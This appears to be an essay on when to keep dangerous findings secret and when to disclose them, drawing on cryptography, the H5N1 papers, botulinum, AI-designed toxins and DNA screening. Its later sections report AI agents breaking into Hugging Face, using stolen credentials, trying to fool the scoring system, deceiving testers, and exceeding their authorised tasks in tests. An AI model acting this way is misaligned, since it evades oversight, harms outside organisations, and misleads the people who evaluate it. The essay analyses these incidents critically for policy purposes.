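The earlier secrets in the table stayed exclusive for seven years on average because very few people outside government worked on cryptography in the 1970s. A gap that long would seem to support the government, since most of the repairs might be complete before anyone else had the finding. But even with so few people in the field, the MIT researchers needed only about six months to find a practical system once Diffie and Hellman had published the general idea.

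In 2026 two companies made their discoveries separately within what they call "recent months". They haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses, so this may not strictly be rediscovery. They are also a poor guide to how quickly a foreign laboratory could follow, since both are in the same region, hire from the same universities and train similar models. Still, the success of both suggests that the ability comes with a sufficiently capable model and does not depend on one exceptional mathematician.

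The difference greatly affects whether secrecy can last until systems are repaired. Suppose the finding has a constant chance each month of reaching an outsider. If such secrets last seven years on average, the chance that no outsider has it is 92% at the end of June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have moved their own systems, and 56% at the end of 2030. If they last six months on average, which is roughly the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones in cyberattack ability, the chances are 32% and about one in 3,500. An attack on encryption may take longer than six months to rediscover, but the average would have to be many times longer for secrecy to last through a repair that runs until 2030.

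A pause may also shorten the American lead. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. That comparison probably exaggerates the loss, because the company can keep improving its models without asking them about encryption. But a Chinese laboratory that continues this research could find a weakness first, and American defenders wouldn't know to prepare for it.

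Clearance rules could do more lasting harm. AI companies employ experts from many countries, and Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers feared losing access to their own research if the government classified it. The secrecy order of 1987 put the Israeli inventors in the same absurd position, but the government could reverse it in days. It is harder to get back a researcher who has lost a job or moved to a foreign competitor, and who still has a good idea of where to look.

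These facts support keeping the methods of attack secret for a limited time, because the delay gives defenders a head start they can't get any other way. The case for hiding which algorithms are affected is much weaker, since outsiders began guessing within a day and defenders need to know in order to set priorities. The government could first brief NIST, allied governments and the operators of essential systems, and announce when it will name the algorithms publicly.

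The NSA's first look could have similar limits. The agency would have a fixed number of days to assess a finding and would have to involve CISA and NIST from the start. For a longer delay, it would need the agreement of a panel it didn't control, like the one the 1981 study group proposed. A modern panel would need cleared cryptographers from outside the intelligence agencies and, unlike the original, the power to end a delay.

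## Publishing part of a dangerous result: influenza, toxins and AI

Researchers can announce the conclusion of a dangerous study and withhold the details that would let someone repeat the work. Everyone gets the warning, and people with a good reason to see the details can ask for them. The US government first asked virologists to do this in 2011, but the plan collapsed in just over three months.

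### The two bird flu studies

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. In 2011 nobody knew whether it could ever spread easily from person to person. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid two teams to investigate, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The teams separately produced altered viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, the animals scientists most often use to study how flu spreads among people.

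It is less clear how dangerous the new viruses were. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, Kawaoka's virus killed none of the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Accounts of Fouchier's virus differed, and experts later disagreed about whether it was as deadly as the original.

Fouchier had already announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and called it "very bad news", according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The general finding was therefore public before anyone had reviewed its security risks. NIH, which had funded the work, didn't realise the results could be misused until the teams submitted their papers, Fouchier's to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

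The government then turned to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that can advise but not give orders. On 12 October eight of its members began receiving the two manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The rest of the board soon joined the review, which took five and a half weeks, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

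On 20 December, NIH announced that the board had unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. According to the official statements reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), governments could prepare better if they knew that the virus could adapt to mammals, and they didn't need the methods to know that. The government also promised to find a secure way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

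Both teams reluctantly agreed, and the journals held the papers. On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. The pause eventually lasted a year, according to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025).

### Why nobody could share the details selectively

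The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including both lead researchers, the journals' editors and experts from countries where H5N1 was circulating. They agreed unanimously that nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the details only with selected people. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, send the information securely to laboratories around the world, and stop the recipients from passing it on. The group also noted that the methods weren't new, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out the removed details.

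Most of the group therefore preferred to publish both papers in full, after a delay to explain the research to the public and review its safety. According to *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), a report from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, two participants disagreed: Paul Keim, who chaired the US board, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had funded the studies.

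The group wasn't neutral. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, pointed out that it included many scientists and that the WHO had a virus-sharing agreement to protect. Under that agreement, countries send samples of flu viruses to international laboratories and receive some of the benefits of the research. The researchers had obtained their samples through the WHO's network. A country that had supplied viruses might have stopped if Americans refused to let it see the results, which would have given everyone less warning of a natural pandemic.

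Export law made selective sharing even harder. The United States and the Netherlands both restrict the export of information, as well as equipment, that could help someone make weapons. Basic research is normally exempt, but in the United States only if researchers share it openly. Once the two teams agreed to limit who could read their papers, they could no longer rely on that exemption and needed licences to discuss the details with foreign colleagues, who were among the people the government had promised to inform.

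When the board met again in March, the rules required officials to get special licences so that foreign experts could read the new manuscripts, and the experts had to hand back their paper copies afterwards. Michael Imperiale, a board member, said officials had told the board that "various legal and security impediments" ruled out sharing the details with only some people, according to NPR's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012). The board could now recommend only publishing everything or publishing nothing.

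### The board's reversal and the Dutch licence

On 30 March the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides of the argument.

The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't soon help anyone misuse the research. New information about how H5N1 was evolving in nature suggested that health officials could use the results to spot dangerous strains and choose vaccines. The majority also feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be hiding useful health research.

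The minority thought that Fouchier's paper could help someone misuse the research immediately. They expected its benefits to come slowly, because flu monitoring was too weak to catch a fast-spreading strain in time. Natural viruses might also evolve differently from the laboratory ones, so officials who focused on the published mutations could miss more important changes.

The reversal doesn't show that the board's first judgement was wrong. By March the authors had revised their papers, the members had heard a classified briefing, and partial publication was no longer possible. The board didn't say how much each of these changes mattered, and one dissenting member complained that the whole process was flawed. NPR reported that a big reason the board recommended full publication was the lack of a system for sharing the details without publishing them, so it might have kept to its original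 advice if one had existed. Both sides still wanted the government to create such a system for future cases.

NIH accepted the new recommendation on 20 April, but the Dutch government still required Fouchier to get an export licence before submitting the revised paper to *Science*. Fouchier argued that the work was exempt basic research and at one point promised to submit it without a licence, which could have led to six years in prison. He eventually applied under protest. The Dutch trade minister granted the licence on 27 April, citing the American decision among other reasons, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

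Erasmus Medical Center went to court over the licence requirement and lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling because it found that Erasmus, having already received its licence, had no case. Dutch researchers still don't know whether the government was entitled to demand one.

*Nature*'s editors announced that they would never again consider removing key details or limiting a paper to selected readers, while *Science*'s editors supported an international system for doing so. The US government concentrated on reviewing risky research before paying for it. Under a 2013 policy, officials could fund certain H5N1 experiments only if they expected the researchers to share the results widely, which ruled out funding those experiments if the results were expected to be too dangerous to publish.

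This works for experiments whose results are predictable, but some dangerous results are unexpected. In 2001 Australian scientists who were trying to control mice accidentally made a mouse virus that could overcome vaccination. An AI developer faces the same problem if it trains a general model and only later discovers that the model is good at something dangerous.

### The toxin that seemed to have no antidote

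A second biological case shows the harm of withholding details without a way to share them. Botulinum toxin, which bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxins in case of an attack. In October 2013 a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported that bacteria from a sick baby had produced a new form, "type H", which the available antitoxins couldn't neutralise.

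Arnon asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to publish the discovery without the toxin's genetic sequence, and its editors agreed. They expected Arnon to share the data privately with qualified researchers. One reviewer had advised waiting a year or two and then publishing everything, because the paper had little medical value without the sequence.

NPR's *Who's protecting whom from deadly toxin* (2014) showed that Arnon shared little privately. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, first asked for the bacteria in 2011. At a meeting in May 2012, officials from several agencies asked again so they could test the government's antitoxins. Arnon didn't supply the bacteria until January 2014. When a German researcher asked for only part of the sequence to improve diagnostic tests, Arnon suggested searching the internet for botulinum and Iran.

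The CDC then found that the stockpiled antitoxin worked. GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014) reported the result that December, less than a year after the agency received the bacteria. The same month, government scientists published the sequence, which showed that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and probably shouldn't be classed as a new lettered type. Susan Maslanka of the CDC told CIDRAP that the Californian team might have used a weaker, older antitoxin, though this was a guess.

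If the CDC had received the bacteria when it first asked, it could probably have discovered this before the paper came out. Instead, doctors and officials spent more than a year believing there was a poison they couldn't treat, and anyone looking for a weapon could read the same claim. Other laboratories couldn't check the claim because they had neither the bacteria nor the sequence.

The missing sequence explains at most part of the delay. The CDC needed the bacteria for its tests, and Arnon could have sent them without publishing anything. But with the sequence, other specialists could have compared the toxin with known types and might have questioned the claim earlier.

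The government had not asked for this secrecy. Korch (2014) wrote for the US health department in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* that officials had neither reviewed the manuscripts nor recommended withholding the sequence. The California department had said the opposite and later apologised. Arnon had also worried that anyone could request the sequence under the state's public records law, and the team had deleted emails that might contain sensitive information. The public laboratory had to devise its own system for keeping the sequence secret, and that system kept it from the people who needed it.

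Keim, who had opposed full publication of the flu papers, praised Arnon's team for recognising the danger but thought it should have shared the bacteria and the sequence sooner, under confidentiality agreements. Keim suggested that a neutral third party could hold the data, or that the secrecy could have an expiry date, to prevent scientists from using security as an excuse to keep data from competitors.

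### Toxic molecules designed by computer

The Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory, which works on protection against chemical and biological weapons, holds conferences on how new technology might affect those weapons. It invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new drugs, to speak about misuse. The company's researchers had never seriously considered misuse before. Their software normally avoided molecules it predicted would be toxic. For the talk, they had it look for toxic molecules instead.

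*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins, describes an experiment in which software took less than six hours to produce about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. Some were known nerve agents that the researchers hadn't included in its training data, and others were new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity.

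The researchers published the general idea and the result, but withheld the new molecules' structures and the model they had used. They made none of the molecules. Two of the four authors came from outside the company and knew weapons control. Lentzos studied biological threats at King's College London, and Invernizzi worked at the Spiez Laboratory. The company therefore had expert advice on what it could safely say, but no independent body made the decision.

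The number of molecules makes the danger sound greater than the experiment showed. Predictions of toxicity can be wrong, and to turn a design into a weapon, someone would still have to find a way to make the substance, obtain ingredients that many countries control, and survive handling it. The nerve agents among the designs were better evidence of danger, because scientists already knew they were deadly.

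Withholding the list may not have helped much either, because the researchers had relied partly on public data and admitted that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. In Bostrom's terms, Urbina and colleagues withheld a data hazard but published an idea hazard. They judged that other companies needed the warning, and it reached people who could act on it. They offered no fix, but they suggested that developers provide such models through a controlled online service and that a hotline be set up for reporting suspected misuse.

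### Microsoft's repair of DNA screening

Three years later, another team published a warning along with a fix. Many DNA synthesis companies use software to check customers' orders against known dangers. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the software wouldn't recognise it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* is named after this idea, which resembles rewording a sentence to get past a plagiarism checker.

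Horvitz and a colleague, Bruce Wittmann, first tested the idea while preparing for a workshop at the University of Washington that October. With David Baker, a protein designer at the university, they generated alternative versions of the toxin ricin on a computer and had four companies screen them. Virtually all the versions passed, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House National Security Council, advised them against distributing their paper.

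Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers kept the work confidential for about two years. They treated the weakness much like a software flaw under coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

For the full study, the team used AI tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern. It then used another AI program to predict which versions would still fold into the right shape, and sent the sequences to four developers of screening software. The team worked only on computers and made none of the toxins.

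Thousands of the sequences went undetected, according to Microsoft's summary of *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), the resulting paper in *Science*. The team and the developers then improved the programs, which caught on average about 97% of the sequences most likely to remain functional. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) likewise reports that each updated program still missed a few percent. The team distributed the fix to DNA synthesis companies worldwide, and the paper was published on 2 October 2025.

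A protein that a computer predicts will fold into the right shape may not be toxic, so nobody knows how many of the missed sequences were dangerous. The improved detection rates also come from sequences that the programs' developers had helped to study, and a newer design tool could produce versions that the programs recognise less well. Screening software will need further repairs as design tools improve.

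Few synthesis companies would have had time to fix anything if Microsoft had published in 2023. The secrecy probably did little harm, because the people able to make the repair were taking part. But a repair protects the public only if companies use it. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) says that most screening is still voluntary and that standards vary between companies. Researchers can't change that by private agreement, so legislators needed to hear about the weakness too.

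### How managed access works

Microsoft's team didn't put its most sensitive data, including the redesigned sequences, in the paper. It arranged *managed access*, which means giving the dangerous details only to applicants whose identity and purpose someone has checked. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the data and decides on requests. It works roughly like this:

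1. The authors sort their data and code into tiers according to how much harm each part could do.
2. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving a name, an institution and a purpose.
3. Reviewers check the applicant and judge whether the purpose is legitimate and which tier it requires.
4. An approved applicant accepts conditions on using and sharing the material, and receives only what the project needs.

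The arrangement also lets IBBIS release material more widely once it is no longer dangerous, and Microsoft provided money to keep the service running. The arrangement is close to what Keim proposed after the botulinum case. IBBIS has no rival research to protect, and scientists can seek to check the findings without depending on the authors' goodwill.

Managed access was easier for Microsoft than it would have been for the flu researchers. Microsoft's team had two years to arrange it, and relatively few people needed the full data. In 2012, health laboratories in many countries wanted the H5N1 details within months. More users make a leak more likely, and a nonprofit has little power to punish someone in another country who breaks an agreement.

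The reviewers may also favour people who already have good connections. A scientist at a famous university can easily prove their identity and purpose, whereas an independent researcher or someone from a poorer country may struggle. IBBIS could reduce this problem by publishing its criteria, how many applications it rejects and why, without naming anyone.

AI developers can use much of this system to share test questions, records of a model's answers and reports on how people got past its safeguards. A dangerous model is harder to share in this way. The developer can monitor approved researchers and withdraw their access if they use the model on the developer's computers, but not if they receive the weights.

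### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

OpenAI tried a different kind of partial publication in February 2019 with its language model GPT-2. It described the model and released a small version, but withheld the larger versions, the training code and important parts of the dataset. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. In May it released a somewhat larger version and offered the biggest ones to partners working on defences. It released the full model in November.

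Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and some suggested renaming it "ClosedAI". The company did benefit from the publicity. When it released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is a weak basis for judging the decision, though critics could take it as proof that the danger had been small. OpenAI couldn't have known it in February, and people may not notice machine-written text.

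GPT-2 was a very weak model by today's standards, so the case is more useful as an early attempt to create a habit of caution. Crootof records that several other developers followed this example. AI21 Labs, for instance, released a model only as large as those already public. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, reproduced the full GPT-2 but decided not to release it, to help establish a norm of responsible publication.

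Crootof responds to the charge of hype by arguing that a developer should explain what its system can do, what it is withholding and why, so that others can judge whether the danger is real. OpenAI did this better than many later developers. Outsiders could try the smaller versions of its model and see how the text improved from one size to the next.

### What AI companies reveal about biological tests

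AI developers publish much of their evidence about dangerous abilities in *system cards*, which are safety reports on particular models. The Frontier Model Forum's guidelines for biological tests sort the results into three tiers.

| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | The question studied, the general method, the participants' expertise, the main results, the study's limits, and harmless sample tasks |
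| 2 | Governments, other developers and trusted researchers | Complete descriptions of how an attack might happen, detailed methods and analysis, and general ways of getting more out of the model |
| 3 | Only those who need it to make decisions or reduce the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, details of its training data, and private test questions |

For a test made up of questions, the Forum recommends publishing one example with any hazardous part removed, such as the name of a virus. For a test with human participants, it recommends saying how well people did without the model, since readers can't interpret the result otherwise.

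The tier can change with the result. If a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts consulted by the Forum want it to publish more than usual so that outsiders can check the claim. The Forum allows companies to say little about a model that has crossed a danger threshold. This makes sense as a way to prevent misuse, but it gives the public the least evidence about the most alarming findings. A suddenly vague report could also alert outsiders that something is wrong, as the silence of American physicists alerted Flerov in 1942.

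One such report, Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The plans of people who could use only the internet scored 25% on average, while the plans of those who could also use the model without its usual safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out a dangerous level of help, and released the model with stronger protections.

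The card described the test's design, the comparison group and the uncertainty in the scores, most of which belongs in the Forum's first tier. It left out the participants' plans and the full scoring guide. That was sensible, because a good plan would be dangerous and the full guide would show what a good plan needs.

Readers could therefore learn that the model helped these people write better plans, but not which parts it improved or whether the scoring guide rewarded the steps that are hardest in practice. Each group had only about ten people, so a few unusually skilled participants could have changed the averages a lot. An outside specialist with access to the plans could check these points and publish a conclusion without the details. A system card would be easier to trust if it named such a specialist and listed the kinds of information the company had removed.

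### Mirror life: a warning before the capability exists

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a warning about "mirror" bacteria, which nobody could yet make. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. The scientists argued that it might evade much of the immune defence of people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape. It might also have few natural enemies. In the worst case, it could spread through the environment and cause deadly infections in many species.

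Some members of the group had worked towards making mirror cells. The group estimated that making one was at least ten years away. It recommended that scientists not try, and that funders refuse to pay for the work, unless there was convincing evidence that mirror life would be safe. It didn't object to making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as long-lasting drugs. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article so that other scientists could examine the argument in detail.

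The warning could have been an information hazard, because any would-be attacker could learn from it that mirror bacteria might be a terrible weapon. But scientists had publicly discussed making mirror cells for years, and some had received grants to work on them. Keeping quiet about the danger would have let that work continue. There was also no finished organism or complete method to steal, so an attacker who read the report would still have faced years of difficult research.

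The recommendation was also easier to follow because it came early. No company was selling mirror bacteria, few laboratories had invested much in them, and a handful of funders could stop most of the work. Fouchier and Kawaoka, by contrast, had already finished their experiments when the board first saw the work, so the board could decide only what to do with the results.

Predictions made so early can be wrong. Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated, or fear that broad restrictions would also hold back useful work on mirror molecules. Researchers have time to settle these disagreements with safe experiments, such as testing how the immune system responds to single mirror molecules.

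AI developers can publish a similar warning when they expect models to gain a dangerous ability but haven't yet built one that has it. They would have to say what the ability is, what evidence suggests it is coming, and which defences people should prepare. They would usually have much less than ten years, though, and their competitors would be spending billions of dollars on models that might acquire the ability.

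## Telling the public about alarming results and incidents

The mirror-life scientists publicly warned about organisms that nobody had built. AI companies and evaluators more often have to decide whether to publicise something a model has already done.

### The case for telling people quickly

Voters and legislators can't respond to incidents they haven't heard of, and reporting laws cover few incidents. California concluded that its law required no report of the July attack on Hugging Face, but the state's legislators could still question officials about it because the companies had made it public. The Record reported that this and similar announcements had rattled policymakers and raised questions about who is liable and what companies should have to disclose.

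A prompt announcement also gives people more time to prepare. Peter Wildeford told Transformer in 2025 that companies should disclose dangerous capabilities closer to when they notice them, instead of waiting for a product launch. Some companies have disclosed safety results even later than launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published its safety results, so for a while outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had done any safety tests.

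Findings about a model's behaviour are usually safer to publish than findings about what it can do. News that an AI agent ignored its instructions doesn't help criminals, but it lets companies that run similar agents know to supervise them more closely. The exception is the technical detail of an attack, which researchers should report to the software's maintainer before making it public.

### The case for waiting

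Officials often worry that bad news will cause panic. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviewed decades of disaster research and found that people rarely panic after a warning. More often they doubt it and look for confirmation before acting. Financial markets are a partial exception, because an investor who expects others to sell has good reason to sell first. Officials' mixed messages about encryption in December 2026 left investors with a lot of uncertainty.

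False alarms do more lasting damage. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where false alarms were more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%, presumably because people had stopped taking shelter. AI warnings are rarer and vaguer than tornado warnings, so the effect may differ in size, but a researcher who raises the alarm over a faulty test should expect less attention next time.

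An announcement can also encourage rivals, as Google's did when it said it had better quantum circuits. This matters less when the announcement is about a model's bad behaviour. When OpenAI cancelled a model for deceiving its testers, competitors learned that they would face one fewer product in October, but they learned very little about how to build such a model.

Incomplete evidence is a harder problem, because the first explanation of an incident is often wrong and many readers never see the correction. How much this should delay an announcement depends on how wrong early accounts are, which three cases from 2026 partly illustrate.

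| | Hugging Face break-in | UK test of Mythos 5 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | Agents entered the servers on 11 July | 25–28 July | OpenAI hasn't said when it ran the tests |
| First outsiders to know | Hugging Face, which detected the attack itself | GitHub and others affected | Unknown |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 4 August | 28 September |
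| Delay after discovery | 1 day after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents | 7 days | Unknown |
| Missing from the first account | Earlier warning signs, accounts on other services, the agents' main motive | How common the behaviour is, what the agent believed | Test results, examples, comparison with released models |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced the attack before anyone at OpenAI had connected it to the company's own tests. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 20 July OpenAI found that the intruders were its own agents, and a day later it said so publicly.

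The public disclosure was quick, but most of the delay had come earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand how significant this was. A strict deadline for publishing incidents wouldn't have helped, because it would have been counted only from when somebody recognised an incident.

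The first public account, from OpenAI (2026), was openly preliminary and needed several corrections. It referred to a "pre-release" model, which readers could take to mean a coming product. A week later, OpenAI explained that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI also disclosed in that update that agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services.

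A more important correction concerned the agents' motive. OpenAI first said that they had broken in to obtain the solutions to a test. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published their investigation on 26 August. They found that the agents already had a way to produce answers before they broke in, and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could get their cheating past it. A company can respond to stolen answers by guarding them better, but agents that try to fool whatever is checking them are a wider problem, because the company relies on similar checks everywhere else.

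OpenAI deserves some credit for this correction, because it invited the investigators and gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' work. But it also limited the period under investigation to 7 to 13 July, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, reposted by beSpacific (2026). They added that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

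The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did in one week of July, but has to rely on OpenAI for what its staff noticed in May and why nobody acted on it. Forlini also points out that OpenAI left the agents' instructions out of its report. Without them, outsiders can't judge how much the wording of the task encouraged the behaviour.

Waiting until 26 August to publish a single accurate account would probably not have been better. Hugging Face needed to know who had attacked it, and other companies running similar tests could check their own systems in the meantime. The early account did harm by getting the agents' motive wrong, but OpenAI could have reduced that harm by reporting only what the agents had done until someone had read the records to find out why.

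### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

AISI noticed suspicious traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the test runs within about an hour. Before publishing, it told GitHub, worked with the company to remove what the agent had left behind, and notified the users the agent had interacted with. A week was enough time for AISI to tell these people about the incident before they read about it in the news.

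AISI's headline figure, 10 runs out of 122 (about 8%), can mislead because it combines seven models. But AISI also published enough figures for readers to correct that impression. Nine of the 10 runs used Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs, so its rate was about 21%. The rate was 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (one run in 35) and zero for the other five models.

The 21% may exaggerate the danger, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task couldn't be done the intended way. Publishing only "10 of 122" or only "21%" would have been accurate but misleading.

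AISI published before it had determined to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise. It said its analysis was ongoing and the results so far were mixed. Anthropic also planned to assess the test records.

Waiting for that work would probably have produced a better first report, but in the meantime other evaluators would have kept running tests without knowing that open internet access had become riskier.

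### How similar incidents became one story

Readers had trouble telling the summer's incidents apart. On 30 July, between OpenAI's disclosure and AISI's, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic's later assessment covered four incidents. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned its clients that these events had different causes, and that anyone who treated them as the same problem would fix the wrong thing.

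OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet and failed, which calls for stronger barriers. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner had connected them by mistake, which calls for checking the set-up before a test. AISI had allowed access deliberately, so it needed to limit what the agents could reach and watch them as they worked. "AI escapes during testing" would be a poor summary of all three incidents, and it isn't true of AISI's test.

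### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped a model planned for October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the newspaper an interview, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would have announced the decision without the newspaper's story.

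This case had no victim and no flaw to repair. Jain said the model fell short on staying within its authorised task and on telling users accurately what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the same faults far more bluntly. OpenAI gave no figures, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the model occasionally failed to ask permission, as OpenAI's wording could suggest, or lied constantly, as the headline could suggest.

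The omission that mattered most to the public was a comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month and customers were already using for work. Those customers needed to know whether Astra had a milder form of the same faults. They learned that a model they would never use had shown "higher levels of deception", but not how high the level was in Astra.

Where OpenAI gave no details, news coverage turned to other incidents, in which the company's agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in unintended ways. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) had to caution readers that nothing connected those incidents with GPT-6.1 Astra. A few more sentences from OpenAI would have settled whether they were connected without giving its competitors anything of value.

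### Do companies advertise danger or hide it?

A frightening ability is also an impressive one, so a company that warns about its own model can look as though it is selling it. After Anthropic's July disclosure, a headline at Constellation Research asked whether it was a "real worry or marketing". In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed, and in the next sentence as its first to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company's launch slogan was "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.)

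Other critics accuse the companies of hiding what they find. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted many more losses of control to investigators than it had disclosed, and one of the incidents OpenAI published in September was eleven months old. A company could hide findings and still use disclosure as advertising, by publicising what its models can do and staying quiet about how badly they behave. The kind of finding a company volunteers is therefore better evidence of its motives than the number of findings.

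Some actions reveal more than others about whether a company is sincere. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or just advertising. If both kinds of company would announce a dangerous ability, the reader learns nothing about sincerity from the announcement. But suppose a sincere company would cancel a nearly finished model over safety 30% of the time, and an advertiser only 3%. After a cancellation, the probability that the company is sincere rises from 50% to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.03), or about 91%.

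The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence than that. A purely commercial company might have cancelled it too, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. If an advertiser would cancel it 15% of the time, the probability falls to 67%.

OpenAI's earlier slowdown on GPT-6 Astra was more clearly a sacrifice. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called it possibly the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Customers would have welcomed the model's cyber abilities, so a company that only wanted sales had less reason to delay. But the sacrifice was modest, since the model came out in early September.

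OpenAI's disclosure of its role in the Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence about its motives either way. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was examining the evidence, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. OpenAI's later admission that staff had seen warning signs in May is better evidence of candour, since it makes the company look careless and probably helps people who want to sue it.

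Outsiders can't test the charge of concealment because they don't have a list of everything the company found. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. An auditor with the full log could compare discovery and publication dates to see whether the company held back embarrassing findings longer than impressive ones. The auditor could also check whether the unpublished incidents were trivial or embarrassing.

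Anthropic has produced part of such a record. It searched old test transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about. This is more convincing than a bare assurance, but a Claude model was looking for misconduct by other Claude models, so outsiders should repeat the review on a sample.

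AISI has no model to sell, so its warnings are harder to dismiss as marketing, though as a public body it may still want to show that it deserves its budget. In its August report, AISI admitted that it had failed to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and an agency interested only in its reputation would probably have left that out.

### What a useful warning contains

A good warning lets readers judge the danger and do something about it. AISI's August announcement comes fairly close, and its gaps are instructive.

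| Part of the warning | What AISI told the public |
|---|---|
| The claim | In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations |
| The confidence | The behaviour happened, but nobody knows how likely it is outside these tests |
| Who has checked it | AISI itself, with a review by METR still under discussion |
| What readers should do | Check outside code carefully, keep up basic security and join a free government early-warning service |
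| What is withheld, and why | Not stated in the announcement |
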